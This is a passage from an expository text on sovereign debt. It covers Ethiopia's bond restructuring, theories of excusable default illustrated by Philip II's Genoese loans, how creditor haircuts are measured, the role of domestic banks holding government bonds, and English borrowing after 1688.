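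These clauses stop holdouts, but they don't make a government pay or even negotiate. Bondholders now bargain through temporary committees, which large funds form after a default and dissolve after the settlement. These committees can't stop a stock exchange from listing the government's new bonds, and they have no exclusive right to negotiate. Mauro and Yafeh thought that a revived Corporation might help creditors coordinate, but that defection had become more attractive since the nineteenth century. A majority vote also binds only bondholders, and many poor countries owe far more to other governments.

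### Ethiopia's billion-dollar bond

Ethiopia has issued only one international bond, for $1 billion in 2014. In early 2021 it asked for debt relief under the Common Framework, which the G20 group of large economies had set up to bring China, other lending governments and private creditors into one process. The lending governments agreed to suspend payments due in 2023 and 2024 (Paris Club 2023). In December 2023 Ethiopia missed a payment of about $33 million on the bond and said it wanted to treat all its creditors alike.

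The bond was a small part of what Ethiopia owed. Its external debt was 28.9 billion dollars in mid-2024, including 7.4 billion to China, according to TimesLIVE's *Ethiopia expects 'tangible progress' on deal with creditor nations by December* (2024). In July 2025 Ethiopia signed an agreement with a committee of lending governments chaired by France and China. The agreement covered about 8.4 billion dollars, according to stockmarket.et's *Ethiopia reaches debt treatment agreement with official creditors*, and committed Ethiopia to "comparability of treatment", meaning that other creditors had to give similar relief.

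The government and a committee of funds holding about 45% of the bond then went through several sets of terms:

| Date | New bond | Cut in principal | Interest | Extra for bondholders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $840 million | 16% | 4.75% | Disputed | Bondholders refused |
| January 2026 | $850 million | 15% | 6.125% | Payments tied to exports | Official creditors refused |
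| May 2026 | $880 million | 12% | 6.15% | None | Bondholders refused |
| June 2026 | $880 million | 12% | 6.15% | Right to buy a future bond | Both sides accepted in principle |

In January, Ethiopia and its bondholders had agreed on a deal, but the governments that had lent to Ethiopia stopped it. They thought the bondholders would probably give up very little, because payments tied to exports could make up for much of the cut. Relief from one group of creditors makes it easier for a country to pay the others, so the governments feared that their taxpayers would be subsidizing investment funds. Ethiopia's Ministry of Finance explained in *Ethiopia announces assessment of Official Creditor Committee* (2026) that going ahead would conflict with the agreement of July 2025. Ethiopia could not risk losing relief on 8.4 billion dollars of debt to complete a deal on 1 billion.

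The bondholders' committee called the decision completely unreasonable and said it had no option left but to sue in the English courts (*Statement of the Ad Hoc Bondholder Committee*, 2026).

The chairs of the official committee approved the May offer before the bondholders saw it, but the bondholders turned it down. The ministry's *Update on the restructuring of Ethiopia's 6.625% Notes due 2024* (2026) compares the losses for the two groups of creditors. The bondholders would have lost 10% of the present value of their claim, against 12.5% for the official creditors, but would have taken a larger cut in payments during the IMF programme, 48.5% against 33.5%.

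The June deal kept the same bond and added a warrant, the right to subscribe to a new seven-year bond of up to 1 billion dollars. Under the terms the ministry published in *Ethiopia reaches agreement in principle with Ad Hoc Committee of bondholders* (2026), holders could use the warrant in a one-year window from July 2028, and the new bond would pay 4.5 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds. If investors by then want only 3.5 points more and Treasuries yield 4%, the new bond would be worth nearly 5% more than holders paid for it, a gain of about 47 million dollars on the whole issue. If investors want more than 4.5 points, holders can let the warrant lapse. Ethiopia can also buy out the warrants for at most 90 million dollars.

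The official creditors accepted this but warned, in a letter the ministry published with *Ethiopia announces favourable Comparability of Treatment assessment of Official Creditor Committee* (2026), that if the warrant gave bondholders excessive benefits, they would adjust their own relief to compensate themselves. Ethiopia would bear the cost of that adjustment and could end up paying both groups more.

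The bondholders also blamed the IMF. In the Ethiopia Ad Hoc Bondholder Committee's *Statement on the Conclusion of Restricted Discussions with Ethiopia* (2026), they complained that the IMF had forecast goods exports of 3.6 billion dollars for 2024–25, when the actual figure was 8.3 billion, and that the official creditors still insisted on relief based on outdated forecasts. Their criticism of the forecasts was fair, although lenders prefer figures that show a country can pay them more. One committee member, Morgan Stanley Investment Management, dissociated itself from the criticism. Another, the hedge fund Farallon, thought the deal gave Ethiopia too much relief and still favoured a lawsuit, but went along with the others.

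Ethiopia opened the exchange offer on 25 November 2026. If holders of at least 75% of the bond agree, the exchange can bind all holders, including those who vote no. The committee's 45% was enough to block a deal but not to pass one, so the government needed holders of roughly another 300 million dollars, as Mereja's *Ethiopia Eurobond deal* reported. Holders who accept by 11 December get an extra 5 dollars for every 1,000 they hold, which gives them a reason not to wait. The offer also spreads the cost of organizing by taking about 9.6 million dollars of the committee's expenses out of the missed interest due to all holders, according to Capital's *Ethiopia launches exchange offer to restructure $1 billion sovereign bond* (2026). Under the June deal, Ethiopia also pays the committee a fee of 10 million dollars, about 2.2% of its members' holdings.

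In early December the offer was still open and the bond still in default. Settlement was planned for 18 December, and the offer would lapse if the exchange didn't settle by the end of the month. The rating agency Moody's was considering raising Ethiopia's ratings, but allAfrica's *Moody's Places Ethiopia's Credit Ratings Under Review for Possible Upgrade* reported that the agency would leave them unchanged if the vote fell short of 75%.

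## Default that lenders excuse, and how haircuts are negotiated

Both groups of Ethiopia's creditors had agreed to take a loss and ended up bargaining over its size. Most theories of repayment treat such a loss as a broken promise, but another view is that the lenders accepted the risk of it when they made the loan.

### A loan that works like insurance

Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, argued that although a bond promises a fixed sum, both sides understand that the borrower will pay less if things go badly for it. A default is excusable if it follows events that lenders can verify and that both sides had tacitly accepted as a reason to pay less. Lenders forgive such a default and keep lending. They cut off a government only if it pays less than its circumstances justify.

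Suppose a bond promises 10 next year, but everyone expects the government to pay only 5 if the harvest is bad, which has a probability of 0.2. The expected payment is 9, so if a safe loan earns 5%, lenders will pay 9/1.05, or 8.57, for the bond. They earn 16.7% when the government pays in full and lose 41.7% when it doesn't, for an average return of 5%. The lenders have no grounds for complaint after a bad harvest, because the price they paid already allowed for the haircut.

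The government, for its part, has bought insurance. It could have borrowed 8.57 with a safe loan and repaid 9 whatever happened. Instead it pays 1 more than that in four years out of five, and 4 less in the fifth. In Grossman and Van Huyck's model, the ideal payment rises and falls with the country's income:

$$R(z) = (1+\rho)b + (z - \bar z)$$

Here $b$ is the loan, $\rho$ is the safe interest rate, $z$ is the country's income and $\bar z$ is its average income. Suppose income is 50 in good years and 45 in bad ones, with an average of 49. The country pays 10 in good years and 5 in bad ones, which leaves it with 40 either way. If it had borrowed only 3.81, it would pay 5 in good years and nothing in bad ones, so even a total default can be excusable.

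A government that buys ordinary insurance has to trust the insurer to pay after a disaster. Lenders hand over the money beforehand, so the government can borrow from thousands of small investors it could never collect from after an earthquake.

The government is most tempted to cheat in a good year, when it owes the most and has no excuse. If its reputation is worth only 9 to it, it will never pay 10. It can still promise to pay 9 in good years and 5 in bad ones, but lenders will then advance only 7.81. To borrow the original 8.57, it would have to pay 9 every year, which would leave it with no insurance against bad years. A weak threat of punishment therefore leaves the borrower worse off, even if the borrower never cheats. The model also assumes that a government's own savings can't provide the same insurance, so it depends on one of the replies to Bulow and Rogoff being right.

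### Philip II and his Genoese bankers

Philip II of Spain (reigned 1556–1598) borrowed the equivalent of about 60% of Spain's GDP and stopped payments to his bankers four times. In *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, Drelichman and Voth (2013) read all 434 surviving short-term loan contracts from 1566 onwards and disagreed with historians' long-held view that Philip was bankrupt and his lenders were foolish.

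The king had two kinds of debt. Most of it was in long-term bonds called *juros*, which were backed by particular taxes. He kept paying on these throughout his reign, except for those he had pledged as collateral. When he needed money quickly, usually for a war, he took short-term loans called *asientos*, mainly from bankers in Genoa. He repaid many of these loans from his taxes on American silver, which could supply 40% of his revenue in a good year and very little in a bad one.

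About two-thirds of the *asientos* spelled out what would happen if something went wrong. In 1591 the banker Tomás Fiesco agreed to provide 300,000 ecus, mostly for the Spanish army in Flanders, in return for payments that included 90,100 ducats from that year's silver fleet. (The two coins were worth nearly the same.) If the fleet hadn't arrived by October, the king could pay later from other taxes, with interest of 1% a month. Fiesco's return would then rise only from 23.2% a year to 24%. The king could also put off the same payment for a year even if the silver had arrived. If he did, Fiesco could withhold the last 53,000 ecus of the loan and still collect everything he was owed. That raised Fiesco's return to 39.8%, so delaying the payment cost the king far more when he had no excuse.

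The other contracts followed a similar pattern. When a tax brought in too little, the king got 4.6 extra months on average and the yearly cost of the loan fell by 1.7 percentage points. When he delayed at his own discretion, the cost rose by 4.1 points. Both estimates fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

Loan contracts could not provide for every disaster. By 1575 silver shipments had been poor for three years, the Dutch revolt had grown into a full war, and the king was also fighting the Ottomans. He stopped payment on 14.6 million ducats of *asientos*. Under the settlement of 1577, bankers recovered an average of 62% of what he owed them, paid in *juros*, and lent him another 5 million ducats. Those with good collateral recovered the largest share. In 1596, with military costs high and revenue low again, he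 stopped payment on 7 million ducats, and within about a year the bankers accepted a 20% cut.

The bankers still did well. In *Serial defaults, serial profits* (2011), Drelichman and Voth estimated that the bankers earned 15.5% a year after both settlements, compared with about 7% on *juros*. Pedro and Francisco de Maluenda lent the king money in 1595 at an expected 12.5%, and the default turned that into a loss of about 5% a year. Over all their loans to him, though, the Maluendas made 20.6% a year. By the same estimates, only five of the 60 families who risked money lost any, and all five were small lenders.

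After the default of 1575, the average loan was about the same size as before and interest rates were no higher, which suggests that the default had not shocked the bankers. Drelichman and Voth concluded that the defaults were excusable and served the same purpose as the written clauses in the loan contracts, but for events that no clause could cover.

Some of the evidence fits that reading less well. Philip chose to fight for the Netherlands, and a lender might reasonably refuse to insure a king against his own wars. In 1575 the Crown also declared that the *asientos* had been illegal and stopped the bankers from selling their collateral, which doesn't resemble a claim on an insurance policy. Before 1575, more than half of the clauses let the bankers sell the collateral if the king missed the final payment. Afterwards the bankers didn't charge Philip more to borrow, but they preferred clauses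 that let them swap their claims for *juros* whenever they liked, so that they could get out sooner.

They also stopped lending until he settled. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2011), Drelichman and Voth attribute this lending ban to the "cheat-the-cheater" mechanism that Kletzer and Wright described. The two accounts are compatible, because bankers may accept that a king has a good reason to pay less and still refuse to lend to him until both sides agree on how much less.

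### How large a haircut is

Measuring a haircut is harder than it sounds, because a restructuring usually changes several terms at once. Suppose a government owes 100, due in five years with 5% interest. It replaces this with a bond for 80, due in ten years with the same interest rate, and investors now want a 10% return on its debt. The principal has fallen by 20%. But at 10% the new bond is worth only about 55, so traders who compare it with the 100 owed would call the haircut 45%. Federico Sturzenegger and Jeromin Zettelmeyer proposed discounting both bonds at the same rate:

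$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{present value of the new debt}}{\text{present value of the old debt}}$$

Discounted at 10%, the old bond is worth about 81, so the haircut by this measure is 32%. The measure compares a creditor who accepts the exchange with one who keeps the old bond and somehow gets paid on it, so it shows how much pressure the government needed to apply. *Haircuts* (2005), a study of restructurings between 1998 and 2005, reports average losses ranging from 13% in Uruguay's exchange offer for its foreign debt to 73% in Argentina's 2005 offer.

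*Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2011) applied the formula to all 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010. The average haircut was 37%, and half of the haircuts were between 23% and 53%. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) went back to 1815 and found an average of about 45%, which has hardly changed in two centuries. Governments wiped out the whole debt in only about 3% of defaults, after wars, revolutions or the break-up of a country.

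A single haircut can understate a lender's total loss, because a government needs two restructurings on average to get out of a default, and some have needed seven. Two successive haircuts of 30% cost a lender 51%. Graf von Luckner and colleagues found that early deals in a crisis tend to have smaller haircuts, and that lenders lose more in longer crises.

They also found larger haircuts after deeper falls in output. This is what we would expect if haircuts worked like insurance payments, but bargaining alone would also produce this pattern. In the earlier example from Bulow and Rogoff's model, lenders could extract only 40 billion of the 60 billion dollars they were owed, a haircut of a third. The haircut would be the same whether a drought or a spending spree caused the trouble. But a deep recession that shrinks the country's trade reduces what lenders can extract, so the haircut grows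 even though lenders haven't excused anything. The two theories differ over causes that don't affect a country's bargaining position. For example, whether the government brought the crisis on itself should matter to lenders only if they are selling insurance.

### Do lenders distinguish good excuses from bad ones?

Almost every government that defaults can point to a misfortune, so if lenders forgive the default, a supporter of the theory can always say they accepted the excuse. To test the theory, researchers have to define bad times without looking at how lenders reacted. The theory would then be wrong if governments defaulted as readily in booms as in slumps, or if lenders treated both kinds of default alike. It would also be wrong if the interest lenders collected in good years didn't cover their losses in bad ones. The interest has covered the losses, both on loans to Philip II and on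 average since 1815, but any theory in which lenders are competent would predict that.

The evidence on whether countries default in bad times is mixed. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, compared 169 defaults since 1820 with each country's output relative to its trend. Output was below trend at the start of 62% of the defaults, but it was also below trend in 47% of the years in which borrowers were not in default. In years when output was more than 7% below trend, 4.3% of borrowers began a default, compared with 2.3% when it was more than 7% above. Chile defaulted in 1880 with output over 10% above trend, and kept paying in 1921 with output more than 20% below. In the standard models that Tomz and Wright simulated, at least 85% of defaults begin in bad times.

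More than a third of the defaults happened in good times, which is a problem for the theory. Governments that paid through a slump don't contradict it, since a government needn't use its excuse. Some of the defaults in good times may have had an excuse that output doesn't measure. Philip II's troubles came from silver and war, and a modern government can run out of dollars because export prices fall or world interest rates rise. Other defaults plainly had no excuse, and Tomz and Wright note that many of these followed political upheavals that brought opponents of the debt to power. They conclude that excusable and inexcusable defaults have coexisted.

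Grossman and Van Huyck's theory allows for excusable default only if lenders punish inexcusable default. Ideally, researchers would compare governments that imposed the same haircut, some after a war or a collapse in export prices and others during a boom. If both groups later paid the same spreads and waited equally long to borrow again, lenders would not be distinguishing excusable defaults from inexcusable ones. Tomz found that governments damaged their reputations less if they defaulted during the general collapse of the 1930s, which suggests that lenders make this distinction.

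Cruces and Trebesch tested whether lenders punish larger haircuts more. Earlier studies had treated all defaults alike, and most found little effect on later borrowing. Cruces and Trebesch found that when haircuts were 22 percentage points larger, spreads were 1.5 points higher in the first year after a restructuring and 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. Governments with the larger haircuts were also half as likely to return to the market in any given year.

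This seems to count against the theory, because a country hit by a worse disaster should be able to impose a larger haircut without a penalty. The theory could still be right if lenders punish only the part of a haircut that the disaster doesn't justify. Researchers could test this by predicting each haircut from the size of the shock and checking whether later spreads rise with the predicted part or only with the excess. Countries with large haircuts may also still be in worse shape afterwards, so that lenders charge more because they expect another default. In any case the penalty is modest. If the government borrowed as much again, the penalty would have to last well over a decade to cancel out what the larger haircut saved, as would the surcharge on past defaulters.

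How a government treats its creditors also seems to matter. In *The Output Costs of Hard and Soft Sovereign Default*, Trebesch and Zabel classed defaults as hard or soft by the government's payment and negotiating behaviour and the size of the haircut. GDP fell up to 10% more in hard defaults than in soft ones. Tamon Asonuma and Trebesch found in 2016 that governments that restructured before missing a payment lost less output than those that defaulted first. Their creditors also lost less, an average of about 18% compared with 48%.

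Governments that expect to recover soon are probably more likely to negotiate early and ask for little, so part of the difference would exist regardless of how they treated their creditors. Trebesch and Zabel tried to rule out such explanations, but a government that confronts its lenders may also be confronting its own businesses. A small haircut in an early deal can also mean a second restructuring is coming.

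### Why contracts seldom state the excuse

If lenders and governments both understand that a bond will pay less in bad times, they could write that into the bond. Philip II and his bankers did so routinely, but few modern governments do. In Grossman and Van Huyck's model, a written clause would make no difference, because lenders can already work out what the government will pay. In practice, it could save years of negotiation.

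Drelichman and Voth think Philip's clauses worked because neither side could fake the event or learn of it first. News of the silver crossed the Atlantic at the same speed as the silver, and everyone in Seville could see whether the fleet had come in. Private tax collectors, who had an incentive to collect as much as they could, reported any shortfall in taxes.

The obvious modern equivalent is GDP, but the borrower's own statisticians calculate it. In its 2005 restructuring, Argentina gave bondholders warrants that paid out if the economy grew fast enough. It later changed how it calculated GDP, and under the new method, growth in 2013 fell just short of the required rate. Investors sued, and in 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina owed them about 1.3 billion euros.

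Ukraine's warrants failed for a different reason: payments depended on growth since the previous year, even when the economy was only partly recovering from a collapse. Ukraine issued the warrants in 2015 to bondholders who had accepted a 20% cut in principal. The warrants paid 15% of the value of any growth between 3% and 4% in a year, and 40% of the value of growth above that. After the Russian invasion, the economy shrank by nearly 29% in 2022 and then grew by more than 5% in 2023, which left output at about 75% of its level before the invasion. A formula that compared output with that earlier level would have required no payment. The warrants did pay nothing for a year in which GDP was below about $125.4 billion in current dollars, but Ukraine's GDP was above that even in 2023. More than half a billion dollars therefore came due in mid-2025, while the war was still going on, and Ukraine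 didn't pay. In December 2025 the holders agreed to exchange their warrants, with a face value of $2.6 billion, for about $3.5 billion of ordinary bonds.

Neither country's warrants provided much insurance in any case, because they raised payments in good times but didn't lower the payments on the accompanying bonds in bad ones. Governments mostly issue such instruments at the end of a default, when they and their creditors disagree about the country's prospects. A creditor who expects fast growth will accept a larger haircut in return for a share of it, and a government that expects slow growth thinks it is giving away little. Tying payments to exports would be safer than tying them to GDP, since trading partners keep their own records of the same goods. But other creditors can object to one group getting such a share, as Ethiopia's government lenders did when they rejected its export-linked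 payments.

The closest modern equivalent of Philip's fleet clause is in the bonds from Grenada's 2015 restructuring, which followed its 2013 default. The bonds let Grenada postpone payments after a severe hurricane, an event that outsiders can verify and the government can't cause. After Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024, Grenada used the clause to postpone interest payments without defaulting.

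## Domestic banks that hold government debt

A default can badly damage the economy at home even if foreign lenders forgive it, because a country's own banks usually hold much of its government's debt. This may be one source of the output loss that the standard models assume but don't explain, and of the larger losses that Kuvshinov and Zimmermann found when a default came with a banking crisis.

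Banks have ordinary reasons to buy their government's bonds. The bonds pay interest, banks can sell them quickly when depositors want cash, and other banks accept them as security for short-term loans. Regulators also usually treat them as safe.

Suppose a state owes 60 to domestic banks and 40 to foreigners. The banks have capital of 50, meaning their assets are worth 50 more than they owe to depositors and other lenders. If the state imposes a 50% haircut, foreigners lose 20 and the banks lose 30, which reduces the banks' capital to 20.

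The banks then have to shrink or find new capital. If regulators require capital of at least 8% of assets, capital of 20 supports assets of only 250. The banks still have 470 of their original 500 in assets, so they stop renewing loans, even to healthy firms. A firm that relied on a bank loan to buy materials and pay wages has to produce less.

The government has saved 50, but 30 of that came from its own country's banks. The country as a whole has gained only the 20 it took from foreigners. If the loss of lending costs the country more than 20, it would have done better to pay.

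### When a benevolent government pays

Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014) model this trade-off in *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions*. The government borrows from residents and foreigners, learns whether the coming year offers good investments, and decides whether to repay. Banks then take deposits and invest. The government cares only about its residents, but it must treat all bondholders alike.

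A default also lowers everyone's taxes, including the banks'. If the banks in the example pay a tenth of all taxes, the default saves them 5, and their net loss is 25. Applied to the example, the condition for repayment is

$$\frac{A-1}{1-\alpha A}\,N \ge F$$

Here $F$ is the amount foreigners lose in a default, $N$ is the banks' net loss, $A$ is what the banks earn on each unit they invest, and $\alpha$ is the share of a bank's revenue that its own lenders could seize. This share measures how well the law protects creditors. Better protection lets a bank borrow more on the same capital.

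If $A$ is 1.25 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a bank can invest 4 units for each unit of its own money, at a profit of 0.25 on each. Every unit the banks lose therefore costs the economy 1 unit of profit. A default would cost 25 and gain 20, so the government pays. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a bank can invest 2.67 units, and the cost of default falls to about 17, so the government defaults. A bankruptcy law that has nothing to do with government bonds can thus protect foreign bondholders.

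A rise in world interest rates can also lead a government to default. In the example, banks pay their depositors no interest. If they have to pay 5%, each investment earns them less and they can't borrow as much. The cost of default again falls to about 17, and a government that would have repaid now defaults.

In a bad year there is nothing profitable to invest in, so $A$ is 1, weak banks cost the economy nothing, and the government always defaults. Lenders expect this and charge higher interest to cover it. Banks still want the bonds because they pay out in good years, when banks can invest the money profitably. Many actual defaults began in good times, which is a problem for both this model and Grossman and Van Huyck's.

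The protection for foreigners also depends on who holds the bonds at home. If banks hold few bonds, a default does them little harm. If everyone in the country were a banker, the tax cut would make up for everyone's losses on the bonds and leave the foreigners' 20 as a gain.

### What happens to bank lending

Gennaioli and colleagues' data include 110 defaults between 1980 and 2005, 74 of them accompanied by a banking crisis. In 30 of those 74 cases, the banking crisis was under way or had begun in the three years before the default, and in the rest it began in the same year or later. After a default, credit to the private sector was lower than they would otherwise have expected by 2.5% of GDP, and the shortfall was larger where banks held more government debt.

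The study also found fewer defaults in countries whose banks held more government bonds, as the theory predicts. But that result comes from only 15 countries, and it might also arise because banks avoid the bonds of governments they expect to default. The study adjusts for published ratings of default risk, but a country's bankers may know things the raters don't.

National figures can't show whether banks cut lending because they had lost money or because firms in a recession wanted fewer loans. *Banks, Government Bonds, and Default* (Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi, 2018) therefore compares banks in the same country and year. It covers the bondholdings of 20,337 banks in 191 countries between 1998 and 2012, a period with 20 defaults, all but one in emerging markets. The banks with more government bonds cut lending more. A recession or a devaluation can't by itself explain this difference, because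 it hits every bank in the country.

Banks held about 9% of their assets in government bonds on average. In countries that defaulted at some point, the figure was 13.5% in normal years and 14.5% in default years. During a default, loans grew 7 percentage points more slowly at a bank with average holdings than at a bank with none. About 2 of those points came from banks shifting their assets out of loans, and 5 from slower growth of the whole bank.

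About 90% of the fall in lending came from bonds that banks had held before the default, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Banks, Government Bonds, and Default* (2014), which summarizes an earlier draft of the study. Banks that bought more bonds during a default tended to be large and profitable. Much of the writing on Europe's debt crisis blames weak banks that gambled on risky government bonds at the last minute, but that doesn't seem to be the main cause elsewhere.

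Gennaioli and colleagues don't claim to prove that the bonds caused the fall in lending. Banks with many bonds might also lend to the firms that suffer most in a crisis, and the data don't show which firms borrowed from which banks. The data also don't separate a bank's domestic bonds from its foreign ones, though this may make the effect look smaller than it is. When Gennaioli and colleagues used exact figures from Argentina's central bank for the 2001 default, the estimated effect on Argentine banks was about five times as large.

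The evidence was weaker for the prediction that credit would fall further in countries that protected creditors better. The 2014 study found this pattern, but the bank-level study found no clear difference, although the link between bonds and lending was stronger in middle-income countries than in poor ones.

### Can a state pay its own banks and refuse foreigners?

Everything so far assumes that foreigners and domestic banks take the same haircut. If the state in the example could pay its banks in full and give foreigners nothing, it would gain 40 without reducing lending. The banks' holdings would then give foreigners no protection.

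Broner, Martin and Ventura (2010), in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, explained why a government may find it hard to default only on foreigners. Suppose it announces that it will pay only residents. A foreigner's bond is then worthless to him if he keeps it, but a domestic bank that bought it would collect the full amount. Banks therefore bid against each other for the bond until its price is close to what the government will pay them. By the day of payment, residents hold all the bonds and the foreigners already have their money, so the government can avoid paying only by defaulting on its own people. Broner and colleagues conclude that foreigners could lend to a state even if default carried no penalty, as long as they could always resell the bonds.

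The argument requires time to trade between the announcement and the payment, and a government that can't block sales or check who owned the bonds beforehand. It also requires residents to have enough cash. If they can raise only 10 to buy the foreigners' 40 of bonds, the foreigners get 25 cents on the dollar and the residents keep the rest of the repayment. Banks are often short of cash in a debt crisis, when their depositors are nervous too.

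*Selective Default Expectations*, by Accominotti, Albers and Oosterlinck, compares the prices of identical German bonds in different creditor countries before and after investors lost the ability to trade freely between those countries in the 1930s. The risk that Germany would pay some countries' investors and not others accounted for a third of the extra yield on its external bonds. Investors expected better treatment if their own country had more economic power over Germany.

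Modern governments discriminate too, but mostly by the law that governs a bond. Erce and Mallucci (2018), in *Selective Sovereign Defaults*, separated defaults on domestic-law debt from defaults on foreign-law debt and found that governments usually default on only one of the two. If a government defaults on its foreign-law debt, a foreigner who holds a bond governed by New York law can sell it to a bank in the defaulting country, but the government still won't pay it because the sale doesn't change the governing law.

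This may explain why other researchers, whom Gennaioli and colleagues cite in support of their assumption, found no systematic discrimination between domestic and foreign creditors. A government can treat all holders of a given bond alike and still choose to default on the bonds that foreigners mostly own. But it can't separate the two groups completely this way, since domestic banks often buy their government's dollar bonds and foreign funds buy local-currency ones. The more of the defaulted bonds domestic banks hold, the more they lose.

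A government that chooses between domestic and external default also chooses who suffers. Erce and Mallucci found that credit contracts around domestic defaults, while imports fall sharply around external ones. *Selective sovereign defaults*, an earlier paper by Erce, describes a similar choice, in which an external default makes it harder for the country's private borrowers to raise money abroad and a domestic one hurts those who borrow at home.

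Governments often default on their domestic debt. *A Journey in the History of Sovereign Defaults on Domestic Law Public Debt* (Erce, Mallucci and Picarelli) found 134 defaults and restructurings of domestic-law debt in 52 countries between 1980 and 2018. Governments rarely cut the principal. They more often delayed repayment and changed the interest, which can cost a bank just as much. *Sovereign Defaults at Home and Abroad* (Erce, Mallucci and Picarelli, 2024) found that creditors lost more in domestic defaults than in external ones.

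### Greece, Sri Lanka and Ghana

A government can also impose the haircut on everyone and then refund its banks. In the example, returning 30 to the banks leaves the state with 20, the same as it would have gained from a 50% haircut on foreigners alone. A much smaller refund can be enough to make default worthwhile. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, a refund of 6, paid for by taxes, lowers the cost of default from 25 to just under 20. The banks' losses therefore deter a government only if it can't afford much of a rescue, which is often the case when it has just defaulted and can't borrow.

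Greece could pay to rescue its banks in 2012 because other governments lent it the money. Greek banks took the same 53.5% cut in principal as other private bondholders. They lost about 38 billion euros, far more than their combined core capital, and would have failed without help. Greece's official lenders set aside up to 50 billion euros for the banks, so new debt offset much of the relief Greece got from its bondholders. The chance to sell bonds to Greek banks didn't protect foreign bondholders, because the rescue fund gave banks capital according to their needs instead of paying them for each bond. A bank that bought more bonds from foreigners would have lost more and had to give the state more of its shares in return for capital.

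Sri Lanka spared its banks more directly. It had stopped paying most of its foreign debt in April 2022, and when it restructured its rupee debt in 2023, it excluded the banks' Treasury bills and rupee bonds. Officials argued that the banks were already weak and that depositors might panic. Pension funds had to accept longer bonds with lower interest or pay a higher tax rate. In theory they could have avoided this choice by selling their bonds to the protected banks, but that was unlikely because the central bank managed the largest fund. The banks still faced losses on the government's dollar debt they held.

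Ghana suspended payment on most of its foreign debt in December 2022 and asked domestic bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones that paid roughly half the interest and matured later. It exempted pension funds from this first exchange after unions threatened to strike, but the banks took part and suffered heavy losses. The central bank then lowered the capital they had to hold from 13% of risk-weighted assets to 10% and let them spread the losses over several years. This gave the banks time to rebuild their capital but didn't replace what they had lost. Inflation-adjusted bank lending to private borrowers fell in 2023, but very high interest rates would have reduced it anyway.

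All three governments had a plan for their banks, and all three defaulted on foreigners even though those banks held government debt. Because these cases are all defaults, they can't show how often the fear of a banking crisis has kept a government paying.

### The cost of tying banks to the state

A government could try to make its promise to repay more believable by pushing its banks to hold more of its debt. If the banks in the example held 80 of the 100, a 50% haircut would take only 10 from foreigners and 40 from the banks. The government would have much less to gain from default. But if it had to default anyway, the banks would be left with capital of 10 instead of 20.

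Whether this is a good trade depends on why governments default. If the larger holdings cut the chance of default from 10% to 5%, the banks' expected loss falls from 3 to 2. If most defaults happen because the government has run out of money, the chance might fall only to 8%, and the expected loss would rise to 3.2. Banks with more money in government bonds may also lend less to firms in years when no government is near default.

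Banks and governments in poorer countries have become more closely tied. Martinez and colleagues report that domestic debt rose from about 30% of emerging and developing countries' total debt in 2000 to 46% in 2020. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2022 put government debt at about 17% of bank assets in emerging markets in 2021, a record at the time.

Regulators could limit how much government debt banks hold, but Gennaioli and colleagues warn that this could do harm where banks have few other safe places to keep cash. Banks outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held about 12% of their assets in government bonds, compared with 8% for banks inside it. A limit would also reduce what a government loses at home by defaulting, and foreign lenders could reasonably respond by charging it higher interest.

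## Creditors with seats in parliament

A government that spares bondholders because it fears a banking crisis is protecting the economy, and the bondholders benefit incidentally. Residents who own bonds are also protected if they help decide whether the state pays. The best-known case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

### England before and after 1688

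The Stuart kings were bad borrowers. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal, and demanded a renewal every year while paying nothing. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II, about to go to war with the Dutch, stopped payment on more than a million pounds of short-term debt. He replaced it with long-term loans, and much of the interest on those was still unpaid in 1688.

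North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why the wish to borrow again didn't restrain these kings. Wars were expensive, and a king who might lose his throne this year cared little about the loans he would want in ten years. Concern for his reputation therefore failed to restrain him in wartime, when he needed money most, so lenders needed rules that he couldn't change by himself.

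After 1688 only Parliament could raise new taxes. It could also block spending and audit what the government had spent, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a new tax to pay the interest, so the king didn't decide each year whether to pay. In 1694 the subscribers to a loan of £1.2 million incorporated as the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and couldn't lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. As more of the government's money passed through the Bank, the Bank could respond to a default by withholding the money.

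The king could have ignored these rules too, but Parliament's side had already removed two kings, and it offered William enough tax revenue to fight France. Members of Parliament were no more principled than the Stuarts, but they represented property owners, and North and Weingast thought these owners would veto a default unless they stood to gain from it.

The government owed about £1 million in 1688, or 2% to 3% of national income. By 1697 it owed nearly £17 million, about 40% of national income, and by 1720 £54 million, roughly a year's income. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders would normally charge more to a borrower whose debt had grown fiftyfold, so North and Weingast took the falling rates as evidence that lenders trusted the new system.

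### Did borrowing really get cheaper?

The starting figure of 14% exaggerates the fall. The 1693 loan paid 14% a year only until the holder died. A 1694 lottery loan paid 14% a year for 16 years, but those payments included the return of the principal, so the true yield was under 12%.

*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. They rose and fell with Dutch rates, which a change in England's constitution can't explain. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well, and its debt per person remained below Holland's until about 1780. An earlier working paper, Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that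 the risk premium on British debt rose in the decades after the Revolution. Gregory Clark argued in 1996 that the Revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital, according to Sussman's *Financial Developments in London*.

Lenders may have doubted that the new system would last. James II and then his son had French support, and a restored Stuart king might have disowned the debts of the government that replaced James. This would explain why interest rates were slow to fall, but it also means Britain had good rules for a generation before it could borrow cheaply.

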